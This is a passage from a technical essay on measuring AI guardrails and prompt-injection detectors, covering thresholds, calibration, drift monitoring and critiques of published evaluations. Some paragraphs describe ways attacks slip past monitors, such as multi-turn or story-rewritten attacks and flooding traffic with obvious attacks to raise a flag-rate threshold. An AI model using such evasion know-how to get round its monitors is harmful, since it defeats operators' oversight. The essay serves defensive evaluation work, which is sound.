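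They tried two other fixes. Training on long prompts worked but cost 22 times as much. The rolling attention probe, which averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, did nearly as well after training only on short prompts. But it missed 26% of attacks spread over several conversation turns and 42% of attacks that a Gemini model had rewritten as stories.

They also used the validation data to choose which probes to test, training each design from 100 random starting points and keeping the version with the lowest validation error. That data contained only short prompts, so they couldn't select for versions that also handled long ones.

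Kramár and colleagues originally gave missed attacks a weight of 1, but raised it to 5 because the probes missed too many. For the rolling attention probe, this change reduced the share of long attacks missed from 10.0% to 3.0% and increased the share of short benign prompts flagged from 0.2% to 0.7%.

### One threshold on many datasets

In Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out test, the pooled AUC was 0.912, but the FPR at a threshold of 0.5 varied widely between datasets. It was 0.4% on one set of ordinary instructions, 7.6% on another set of prompts and 17.4% on Enron emails. An operator who had checked only the first set would have expected a false alarm on about one in 250 emails, when the actual rate was about one in six.

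Fomin also looked for the threshold with the highest F1 on each dataset that has both classes. This threshold ranged from 0.01 on BIPIA and deepset to 0.73 on jayavibhav. Keeping the default of 0.5 lowered F1 by 17 points on BIPIA and 8 on deepset, but by less than one on jayavibhav and safeguard. For all the datasets pooled, the best threshold was 0.01, which gave an F1 of 0.848, compared with 0.793 at 0.5.

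Part of this range comes from F1 itself. About 95% of BIPIA's inputs are attacks, so flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.98, and a threshold near zero would look good even if the scores contained no information. Deepset is better evidence of a shift in scores, because only 37% of its inputs are attacks and flagging everything gives 0.54. Lipton and colleagues showed that when scores are correct probabilities, the best threshold is half the maximum F1, which for deepset would be at least 0.27. Its actual best threshold of 0.01 suggests that the probe scored many of its attacks far too low.

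Fomin found these thresholds using the test labels, so an operator couldn't have chosen them in advance. Each dataset had its own classifier, trained on the other datasets, so some of the variation in thresholds comes from differences between classifiers. The pooled optimum of 0.01 would be a bad choice for live traffic, because it reflects a collection in which 47% of inputs are attacks.

### Setting the threshold by the flag rate

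When attacks are rare, an operator can reset the threshold without any labels. The operator scores a sample of recent traffic and places the threshold so that it flags a chosen share q, such as the top 1%. This share includes both kinds of message:

$$q = \pi\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}$$

The TPR must be between 0 and 1, so

$$\frac{q-\pi}{1-\pi} \;\le\; \text{FPR} \;\le\; \frac{q}{1-\pi}$$

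and the FPR can't be negative. The flagged attacks also can't exceed the total number of flags, so the TPR is at most q/π. For a flag rate of 1%, the limits are:

| Base rate | FPR | Highest possible TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.99% to 1.00% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.90% to 1.00% | 100% |
| 1% | 0% to 1.01% | 100% |
| 5% | 0% to 1.05% | 20% |

The FPR never goes much above the target, even if the operator is wrong about the base rate. But the threshold can be too strict when attacks are common. If 5% of messages are attacks, flagging 1% of messages misses at least four attacks in five. Attackers could also exploit the rule by sending many obvious attacks, which would raise the threshold and let subtler ones through. Limiting how many messages each account contributes to the sample would make this harder.

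Tong and colleagues' ranking method also works on unlabelled traffic, but the limit then applies to the share of all traffic flagged. A limit of 0.1% still requires at least 2,995 messages. A sample taken on a Sunday night may still not represent traffic on Monday morning. Cunningham and colleagues applied the same kind of rule to public conversations, rather than their own recent traffic, when they set thresholds to flag 0.1% of WildChat.

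Resetting the threshold on new benign traffic can restore the FPR, but that traffic contains no information about the TPR on new attacks. In the bell-curve example, if all scores rise by 1, keeping a 1% flag rate on benign traffic moves the threshold to 3.33 and the TPR returns to 75%. If only the benign scores rise by 1, the threshold also moves to 3.33, but the TPR drops to 37%. If only the unsafe scores fall by 1, the benign traffic does not change, so the threshold stays at 2.33 and the TPR is again 37%.

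A low flag rate can be misleading. The Gemini attention probe flagged 0.0% of long benign prompts, which is excellent judged by false alarms alone, but it missed 88% of long attacks. Setting a target flag rate for long prompts would have lowered the threshold. How many more attacks the probe would then have caught depends on how well it ranked long attacks above long benign prompts.

### Recalibrating the scores

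Other remedies adjust the scores to improve their calibration and leave the threshold unchanged. Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

Temperature scaling divides the difference between the two label logits, z, by a constant T:

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}$$

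A temperature T above 1 moves scores towards 0.5, which helps if the guardrail is overconfident. But z/T has the same sign as z, so decisions at a threshold of 0.5 don't change. Hu, in *Safety-Flag* (2026), tested six general-purpose language models as moderators on about 1,400 items from seven benchmarks, half of them harmful. Fitting one temperature per model on half the items reduced the ECE on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. For Llama-3.1-8B, the fitted temperature was 9.0, and the model flagged 85% of benign items both before and after scaling.

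An operator who adds temperature scaling also has to convert the threshold, unless it is 0.5. With a T of 9, a scaled score of 0.9 corresponds to a logit difference of 19.8, or an original score above 0.99999999, so a guardrail that kept its old threshold of 0.9 would flag almost nothing.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, ran a harder test by fitting each temperature on one dataset, XSTest, and applying it to others. They also tried two methods that need no labels. Contextual calibration runs the guardrail on a blank input and divides its label probabilities for each real input by those for the blank, which corrects for a general bias towards one answer. Batch calibration instead divides by the average probabilities over a batch of unlabelled inputs. The table averages their ECEs over the six prompt datasets other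 than XSTest.

| Guardrail | "Unsafe" probability for a blank input | ECE, original | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 24.5% | 30% | 29% | 26% | 30% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 1.1% | 25% | 24% | 21% | 26% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 9.5% | 16% | 17% | 17% | 23% |
| WildGuard | 0.5% | 16% | 16% | 24% | 24% |

A temperature fitted on XSTest made almost no difference on other datasets. The two studies used different models, but the contrast with Hu's results suggests that temperature scaling works well mainly when the data used to fit the temperature resemble the data it is applied to.

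Contextual calibration has mixed results because it effectively moves the threshold. An input's new score reaches 0.5 exactly when its original "unsafe" probability reaches that of a blank input. For WildGuard, this lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.005. Its ECE fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on HarmBench's harmful requests, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation data, most of which is benign. We would expect both changes if WildGuard had begun to flag almost everything.

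Batch calibration moves the threshold to the average score in the batch, which is reasonable if about half the inputs are unsafe. On live traffic, where the average might be 0.01, it would flag every message that scores above 0.01. On HarmBench it raised WildGuard's ECE from 6.3% to 30.6%, because the average score there is high and many harmful requests fall below it. Liu and colleagues also suspect that differences in label mix explain the method's poor results.

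All three methods are increasing transformations of the score, so none of them changes the AUC. An operator who only needs to decide what to flag can get the same results by moving the threshold directly. Recalibration is useful when another component uses the score as a probability, such as a cost rule that weighs each message separately. It requires access to the logits or label probabilities.

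### Correcting for a change in the mix

Label shift means that the base rate changes but unsafe and benign messages each keep the same distribution of scores, and therefore the same TPR and FPR. If the operator knows both rates from earlier tests, the flag rate gives an estimate of the new base rate:

$$\pi = \frac{q-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

With a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 1%, a flag rate of 1.5% implies a base rate of about 0.7%. The operator can put this estimate into the cost rule to find the new threshold. However, a rise in the FPR to 1.5% would produce the same flag rate without any attacks. At a base rate of one in 10,000, attacks add only about 0.007 percentage points to the flag rate, so even a tiny error in the FPR makes the estimate useless. The method could help during a large wave of familiar attacks, but it fails if attackers use new methods, because the TPR is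 no longer 75%.

Weighted conformal methods deal with a different change, in which some kinds of input become more or less common but the scores within each kind stay the same. Suppose an operator has 1,000 benign examples, 900 short and 100 long, and the threshold flags five of each, so the FPR is 1%. If half of the new traffic is long, the expected FPR is half of 5/900 plus half of 5/100, or 2.8%.

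To correct for this, the operator gives each old example a weight equal to how much more common its kind has become. Here the weights are 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, for short examples and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for long ones. The method flags a new input with score s and weight w only if

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,s_i \ge s} w_i + w}{\sum_i w_i + w} \;\le\; \alpha$$

where the sums are over the old benign examples and α is the FPR limit. With correct weights, the chance of flagging a new benign input is at most α. This is an average over possible sets of old examples, so it is weaker than Tong and colleagues' guarantee, which gives 95% confidence in the particular threshold the operator has chosen.

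In practice the operator has to estimate the weights, for example by training a classifier to tell old traffic from new. Uneven weights also make the data less informative, so the 1,000 examples above are only about as informative as 360 equally weighted ones. Weighting can't help with a kind of input that is missing from the old data. Kramár and colleagues' validation data had no long prompts, so no weights could have shown how the classifier would perform on them.

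### Labelling a small sample

A few hundred labels are often enough to check the FPR. The operator labels a random sample of flagged messages, multiplies the share of the sample that is benign by the flag rate, and divides by 1 − π, the benign share of all messages, which is close to 1. If 190 of 200 sampled flags are benign and the flag rate is 1%, the FPR is about 0.95%.

Checking the TPR is much harder because the missed attacks are among the unflagged messages. If a million messages include 100 attacks and the guardrail catches 75, a reviewer would have to read about 40,000 unflagged messages to find one of the 25 missed attacks.

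Reading messages that score just below the threshold is more efficient. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the cost rule favours lowering the threshold to include a narrow band of scores when that band has more than one attack per 1,000 benign messages. The operator can check this without knowing the TPR or the base rate. Finding no attacks in 2,995 randomly chosen messages from the band would give 95% confidence that the rate there is below one in 1,000. But reading this band can't find attacks that score far below the threshold, as the long attacks may have done with the Gemini attention probe.

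To estimate the TPR on a new attack, the operator needs examples of it, either taken from incident reports or written by testers. If the guardrail catches 45 of 60 examples, the 95% interval for the TPR is roughly 62% to 85%. That interval is wide, but a sample of this size would easily reveal a failure like the attention probe's.

The operator can also use these examples to compute an AUC on the new data. If the AUC is as high as before but the error rates have changed, a new threshold should help. If the AUC has fallen a lot, the guardrail probably needs retraining. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) reports an extreme case in which no threshold could have worked. It compared pairs of records of AI agents using software tools. The messages and final action were identical within each pair, but in the unsafe version the tool's description lacked some information. Three guardrails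 gave the unsafe version the higher score no more often than chance. A direction in the guardrails' internal activations ordered up to 94% of the pairs correctly, so a new classifier could use information that was missing from the output scores.

A drop in F1 alone doesn't show whether the classifier's ranking is worse or its threshold is badly placed. Jiao and Anderson's own best classifier averaged 86.2% on a version of F1 that weights both classes equally, but 65.7% when they left each test benchmark out of training. Either problem, or both, could explain the lower figure.

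### Monitoring live traffic

Once a guardrail is running, the easiest number to watch is the share of traffic it flags. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers system refused 0.38% of production traffic, compared with 0.05% for the newer system. The comparison is approximate because the systems were measured at different times. Flagged traffic includes any real attacks the system catches, so if attacks are rare, 0.05% is close to an upper limit on the newer system's FPR.

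A low flag rate doesn't show how well a system catches attacks, so Anthropic also paid testers to break its classifiers. In one comparison, Anthropic set the thresholds of an older and a newer design to the same false-alarm level, refusing 0.1% of WildChat. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older design and two in 226,000 on the newer one. The newer design's rate was about half as high, but the older design's rate would have produced only about four weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, so finding two could easily be luck.

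Flag rates are also noisy when they are low. At a rate of 0.05%, a million messages a day produce about 500 flags, and the daily count would usually vary between about 455 and 545 by chance alone. With 10,000 messages a day, the expected count is five, and a doubling to ten could pass unnoticed. A shift is easier to detect in the whole distribution of scores. If benign scores follow a standard bell curve, raising every score by 0.2 is enough to double an FPR of 0.05%. The median of 10,000 scores would also rise by 0.2, which is about 16 times its standard error. The operator should also watch the higher percentiles, because the top scores can change while the median stays the same.

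An overall flag rate can hide a serious problem in a small part of the traffic. Suppose 1% of prompts are very long and the guardrail behaves like the 20-head MultiMax probe. It would block four in five of the long prompts, but the overall flag rate would be only 1.9%, compared with 1.1% if all prompts were short. Measuring flag rates separately by length, language and product would reveal this quickly.

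Running a fixed set of known attacks and benign messages through the guardrail every day also helps. Any change in their scores must come from the software, since the inputs are the same. If an update shifts all the scores, the operator can set a new threshold that flags the same share of the stored benign messages and then check the TPR on the stored attacks. The set won't reveal new kinds of attack unless someone keeps adding them.

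If the flag rate suddenly rises, the operator should read some of the flagged messages before raising the threshold. Suppose daily flags go from 500 to 5,000, and 45 of 50 sampled flags are real attacks. The guardrail is catching about 4,500 attacks a day, and raising the threshold enough to bring flags back to 500 would let at least 4,000 of them through.

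## Reporting the result

An operator choosing a guardrail usually has to rely on someone else's report, often the developer's. The report should let the operator work out how the guardrail would behave on other traffic and at other thresholds, which a single AUC can't do.

### What an adequate report contains

| Item | What a reader needs it for |
|---|---|
| Exact version tested | To know whether the results apply to the product on sale |
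| Sources of the training, threshold-setting and test data | To tell a test on new sources from a test on new rows of old ones |
| Labelling policy of each dataset | To separate real misses from harms that the guardrail isn't meant to flag |
| Overlap check: method, cutoff and number of matches | To judge whether the guardrail had already seen the test inputs |
| How the tester reads the score, including categories and long inputs | To reproduce the ranking, since another reading can give another curve |
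| An ROC curve for each dataset, with a logarithmic FPR axis | To see the part below 1%, which takes up a hundredth of a linear axis |
| AUC with an interval | To judge the ranking overall |
| TPR at stated FPRs, with counts | To see whether a rate depends on two false alarms or two hundred |
| The threshold's value, the rule behind it and the data used | To run the guardrail at the setting that the tester measured |
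| TPR and FPR at that same threshold on every dataset | To see whether the threshold holds on unfamiliar data |
| Expected precision at a stated base rate | To estimate how many flags will be wrong |

A logarithmic axis can't show an FPR of zero, so each curve should start at one false alarm, which is 0.05% for a dataset with 2,000 benign inputs. It also helps to mark the chosen threshold on every curve. If the mark is at an FPR of 1% on one dataset and 6% on another, readers can see that the threshold doesn't carry over.

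### Potential and as-shipped performance

AUC, AUPRC and TPR at a fixed FPR measure how well the guardrail could do on a dataset if someone reset its threshold there. Reports often confuse this with how well the guardrail does as shipped, which only the error rates at the threshold it came with measure.

A classifier can have a high AUPRC but a low F1 at a fixed threshold. Lek and colleagues report both AUPRC and F1 at a threshold of 0.5 for each of their 13 guardrails. On SafeRLHF, a set of labelled AI responses, the smallest ShieldGemma model has an AUPRC of 0.909 but an F1 of only 0.26. If nearly all its flags were right, it caught about 15% of the unsafe responses. A different threshold would have given an F1 of at least 0.77 on this dataset. If no threshold gave an F1 above m, precision at a recall of R could be at most mR/(2R − m), and an AUPRC of 0.909 would then require m to be at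 least 0.77.

The choice of metric also affects which guardrail comes first. Averaged over six datasets, Qwen3Guard-8B ranks first by AUPRC and fourth by F1, while Lek and colleagues' own guardrail ranks fifth by AUPRC and first by F1. They computed F1 at a threshold of 0.5 because operators often don't know the share of unsafe inputs, which they would need to tune the threshold. That is a fair reason to measure the default, and an operator who plans to keep it should go by F1. An operator with a few thousand benign messages of its own can reset the threshold, and should give more weight to how well the guardrail ranks unsafe inputs above safe ones, preferably measured by TPR at the FPR the operator needs.

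Meta's model card for Prompt Guard 2 reports a TPR of 97.5% at an FPR of 1% but doesn't give the threshold that produced them. The card's example code picks whichever label has the higher logit, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5, so someone who copies the code gets an operating point that the card doesn't describe. In Fomin's outside test, the model caught 48.5% of jailbreaks at the default threshold, with an FPR of 0.4%.

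### Comparing classifiers at the same FPR

Suppose guardrail A catches 90% of attacks with an FPR of 4%, and guardrail B catches 80% with an FPR of 1%. These figures don't show which is better, because A may simply have a lower threshold. A fair comparison takes four steps:

1. Choose the FPR from what the operator can tolerate, before looking at any results.
2. Set each guardrail's threshold to reach that FPR on the same benign validation inputs.
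3. Run both guardrails on the same test inputs without changing the thresholds.
4. Report the TPR and the FPR that each one actually had on the test, with counts.

If A now catches 71% at a measured FPR of 1.1% and B catches 80% at 0.9%, B is better for this operator. When one guardrail returns only a verdict, the tester can set the other's threshold so that their FPRs match. The comparison is still fair, but it applies only at that FPR, which the operator may not want.

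Many testers skip the validation data and set the thresholds on the test inputs themselves. This flatters the result, especially on small datasets. Suppose a test has n benign inputs and the tester allows k false alarms. The threshold that catches the most attacks is then just above the benign score ranked k + 1 from the top. On average, the share of new benign inputs that score above this point is

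$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}$$

With 100 benign inputs and one false alarm allowed, the measured FPR is 1%, but the average true FPR is 2/101, or about 2%. The reported "TPR at 1% FPR" is therefore closer to the TPR at 2% FPR. With 10,000 benign inputs and the same measured FPR, the average true FPR is 1.01%, so the problem almost disappears.

Resetting the threshold on each dataset also means that every row of the results table uses a different threshold. An operator with mixed traffic can't run all of them at once, and more test data doesn't fix this.

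### What recent reports show

Many recent evaluations report F1 alone. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives F1 scores on two public datasets for a model that classifies text by a policy its user writes. The larger version scores 79.3% on ToxicChat, where about 7% of prompts are unsafe. A classifier that caught 66% of unsafe prompts with no false alarms would get this score, and so would one that caught all of them with an FPR of 3.9%. The second would raise 39,000 false alarms on a million benign messages.

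If a report also gives the TPR, a reader can work out the FPR:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\left(\frac{2\,\text{TPR}}{F_1} - \text{TPR} - 1\right)$$

where π is the share of test inputs that are unsafe. On the finance examples of Kang and colleagues, Llama Guard 2 has a TPR of 82.8% and an F1 of 64.6%, while the smaller Granite Guardian has 86.0% and 90.4%. If half the examples are unsafe, the FPRs are about 74% and 4%. The TPRs alone would have made the two look similar. Kang and colleagues do report FPRs as well, but the formula is useful for papers that leave them out.

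Independent comparisons tend to test every guardrail at its default threshold. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* ranks guardrails by their average F1 on three public datasets, using 7,232 prompts. The company describes its analysis as independent, but ran the comparison in partnership with Nvidia, whose own guardrails are among those tested. The average combines datasets with very different base rates. A guardrail with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5% would have an F1 of 0.65 on ToxicChat and 0.86 on XSTest, where 44% of prompts are unsafe. Artificial Analysis also publishes recall and specificity (1 minus the FPR), so readers can calculate precision for their own base rate. It publishes the prompts it used too, which matters because it wrote the safety policy for several of the models itself. But each guardrail was tested at only one operating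 point, so the ranking partly reflects where developers set their defaults.

An interval around an average can give a false sense of precision. Jiao and Anderson report an average of 65.7% ± 1.0 on left-out benchmarks, but results on the six individual benchmarks range from 48.3% to 89.4%. That range is a better guide than the interval to the result on a new benchmark.

TPR at a fixed FPR is less common, although Meta, Jacob and colleagues, and Feng and colleagues all use it. An operator can use it directly if the benign test data resemble its own traffic. Meta also compares detectors by the share of attacks they prevent when they reduce an AI agent's usefulness by 3%. The first Prompt Guard scores 67.6% on this measure, and the larger Prompt Guard 2 scores 81.2%. On Meta's jailbreak benchmark, at an FPR of 1%, they catch 21.2% and 97.5% of attacks. The two tests use different attacks and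 limits, so the figures don't conflict, but a buyer who saw only the jailbreak figures would expect a much larger improvement in an agent than Meta measured.

System cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models, often give more detail about how a monitor works than about how well it performs. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking describes a fast classifier that picks out conversations about cybersecurity and a second model that judges them, but its description of this monitor gives no error rates. *chatgpt agent evals and safeguards*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report for an earlier system, ChatGPT agent, cites one figure for that system's monitor, 84% on one test set. If this is the share of harmful outputs caught, readers also need the false positive rate, because a monitor that flagged 84% of all outputs at random would catch about the same share.

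OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a more informative result from an outside tester, SecureBio, which measured how often the model and its safeguards together refused biology requests they should refuse and how often they allowed benign ones.

| System | Harmful requests refused (TPR) | Benign requests refused (FPR) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 4.7% |

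Both rates rose, so we can't tell from these results alone whether the newer system separates the requests better or just refuses more. TPR rose by 16.7 points and FPR by 3.7, a slope of 4.5. At that slope, if one request in 10,000 is harmful, the change is worthwhile when a miss is at least about 2,200 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Real benign requests may be easier to classify than SecureBio's, in which case FPRs in real use are lower and the break-even ratio may be too.

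A flag rate on live traffic avoids that problem, but it doesn't measure the TPR. Cunningham and colleagues cite the 0.38% refusal rate of Anthropic's earlier classifiers as one reason the system was hard to deploy.

### A vendor's test of its own detector

*Gate AI* is a vendor's evaluation of its own prompt-injection detector, Gate, and is more careful than most. It covers 12,111 inputs from 16 public benchmarks and applies one threshold to all of them, with the overall FPR limited to 1%. It also gives results at a second threshold, 0.5, chosen to maximize F1. The last column below applies the published rates to traffic with one attack in 10,000 messages.

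| Threshold | TPR | FPR | F1 | Precision on the test data | Precision on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline (FPR at most 1%) | 95.4% | 1.0% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 (maximum F1) | 98.9% | 4.2% | 98.7% | 98.5% | 0.2% |

F1 is higher at the threshold with four times as many false alarms because about 73% of the test inputs are attacks. That share follows from the published F1 of 84.44% for flagging everything. The vendor's FPR limit is therefore an improvement over maximizing F1.

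The evidence that the threshold is stable is much weaker. The vendor trained five versions of the detector, each on four fifths of the data, and chose a threshold for each on a further validation sample. The thresholds were 0.20, 0.40, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.65, which the vendor calls "tight clustering". Gate's scores are close to calibrated on this data, so they can be read as probabilities. By the cost rule, a threshold of 0.20 then treats a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm, and one of 0.65 treats it as about half as bad. The five F1 scores cluster tightly, between 98.48% and 98.68%, but this mainly shows that F1 hardly changes with the threshold when most inputs are attacks. The table of thresholds omits each version's FPR, which an operator would want to know. These thresholds also maximize F1, so they are weak evidence about the stability of the headline threshold.

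The report is inconsistent about how the vendor chose the headline threshold. One passage describes a search over the test predictions, and another describes the use of separate validation data. This probably matters little for the overall FPR, because the threshold is a single number and the test has roughly 3,260 benign inputs.

It matters more in the comparisons with rival products, where the vendor resets Gate's threshold on each dataset to match the rival's FPR. The vendor acknowledges that this uses the test inputs twice and slightly overstates the result. On BIPIA, which has 125 inputs, Gate's F1 is 80.2% at the headline threshold and 91.9% after a reset to an FPR of 0%. If there were no false alarms at either threshold, the TPR rose from 67% to 85%. But an FPR measured on so few inputs is imprecise. Even if all 125 were benign, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval would be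 2.9%.

The vendor also leaves out a reset result when every available reset would lower Gate's score, so these comparisons can only help Gate. The separate column for Lakera Guard, a commercial rival, doesn't have this filter. In that column, matching Lakera's 0.7% FPR on the deepset dataset lowers Gate's F1 from 90.8% to 88.7%, still above Lakera's 82.3%.

Results on ILION-Bench, a set of 400 inputs, show why the two questions need separate answers. At the headline threshold, Gate's F1 is 74.6%, below Lakera's 80.9%. When Gate's threshold is reset to match Lakera's FPR, its F1 rises to 83.9%. But that FPR is 29.5%, so the comparison is of little use to an operator who can tolerate only 1%. For another comparison on this dataset, the vendor drew samples of 380 from the 400 inputs without replacement and got an interval of 83.7% to 85.5% for Gate's F1. These samples share nearly all their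 inputs, so their F1 scores hardly differ and the interval is much too narrow. Resampling with replacement would give an interval of roughly 81% to 88%, with a lower end close to Lakera's 80.9%.

Gate ranks first on eight benchmarks, but its headline results come from cross-validation by row, so each version of Gate had trained on other rows of the same benchmarks. The rivals' figures come from earlier publications, and not all of those products will have had the advantage of similar training. The vendor also notes that the deployed model has had further training on internal data. The results are therefore for a similar model, and a customer would still need to test the version on sale.

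### A weak report and its replacement

Here is an invented but typical claim:

> Our guardrail achieves an AUC of 0.98 on a public benchmark.

A full report on the same guardrail might read as follows.

> We tested version 3.1 of the guardrail, which flags requests for help with violence, weapons, cyberattacks or fraud. We trained it on 50,000 prompts from four in-house sources, set its threshold on 10,000 benign prompts from a fifth, and tested it on a sixth and on three public datasets. We ran the public tests last and changed nothing afterwards. Before the public tests, we removed 41 public prompts that had an exact or near copy in our training data (a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8 on three-word sequences). Two people then relabelled 200 random prompts from benchmark A under our policy, without seeing the scores. They disagreed with 18 of the original labels. The results below use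 the original labels. The score is the logit of "unsafe" minus the logit of "safe" for the first output token. We split prompts longer than 4,096 tokens and keep the highest score. The guardrail flags scores of 2.36 or more. We chose this threshold to give 95% confidence that the FPR is at most 1% on prompts like those in the fifth source, where it flagged 83 of 10,000.

| Test data | Unsafe / benign | AUC (95% interval) | TPR at 1% FPR, threshold reset | TPR as shipped | FPR as shipped | Precision if 1 in 1,000 is unsafe |
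|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house, sixth source | 1,000 / 4,000 | 0.991 (0.987–0.995) | 88% (880) | 87% (870) | 0.9% (36) | 9% |
| Benchmark A | 800 / 2,000 | 0.980 (0.973–0.987) | 74% (592) | 88% (704) | 4.3% (86) | 2% |
| Emails with hidden instructions | 300 / 1,200 | 0.930 (0.910–0.950) | 41% (123) | 24% (72) | 0.2% (2) | 13% |
| Harmless questions about dangerous topics | 0 / 1,500 | none | none | none | 11.4% (171) | none |

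> The reset column uses thresholds fitted to the test data, so it slightly overstates performance. We don't report TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, because it would depend on four or fewer false alarms in each dataset. The plot shows an ROC curve for each dataset that contains both classes, on a logarithmic FPR axis, with our threshold marked.

The original claim was true, but it omitted that the threshold gives more than four times the intended FPR on benchmark A. An operator with similar traffic could raise the threshold, but would then catch 74% of attacks instead of 88%. On emails the threshold is too high, but even after it is reset, the guardrail misses more than half of the attacks, so it needs better training data. The 13% precision on emails is based on only two false alarms, so the true value could easily be much lower.

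### What a developer can disclose

A developer can report all of this without publishing the training data. It can describe each source in general terms, with its size, dates, languages and share of unsafe inputs, and publish the labelling policy with a few examples written for the purpose. OpenAI, for example, describes its private test of misuse monitors as a mixture of borderline cases from real traffic, conversations chosen by its investigators and synthetic examples, so readers can tell that the test is harder than ordinary use. Meta also describes the mix of data behind Prompt Guard 2, but its model card would be more useful if it gave the number of benign prompts on which the 1% FPR is based.

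Besides publishing the number of overlaps with each public benchmark, the developer could let an outside auditor repeat the check under a confidentiality agreement. Publishing hashes (short codes computed from the text) of the training prompts is riskier, because anyone can hash a guessed prompt and look for a match.

A file with the guardrail's score for every public test input is probably the most useful thing to release. Readers could then draw their own curves, choose other FPRs, correct labels they disagree with, and compare two guardrails on the same inputs. If the developer worries that exact scores would help attackers or competitors, it can replace them with ranks across all the datasets combined and mark where the threshold falls. The ROC curves and the error rates at the threshold stay the same.
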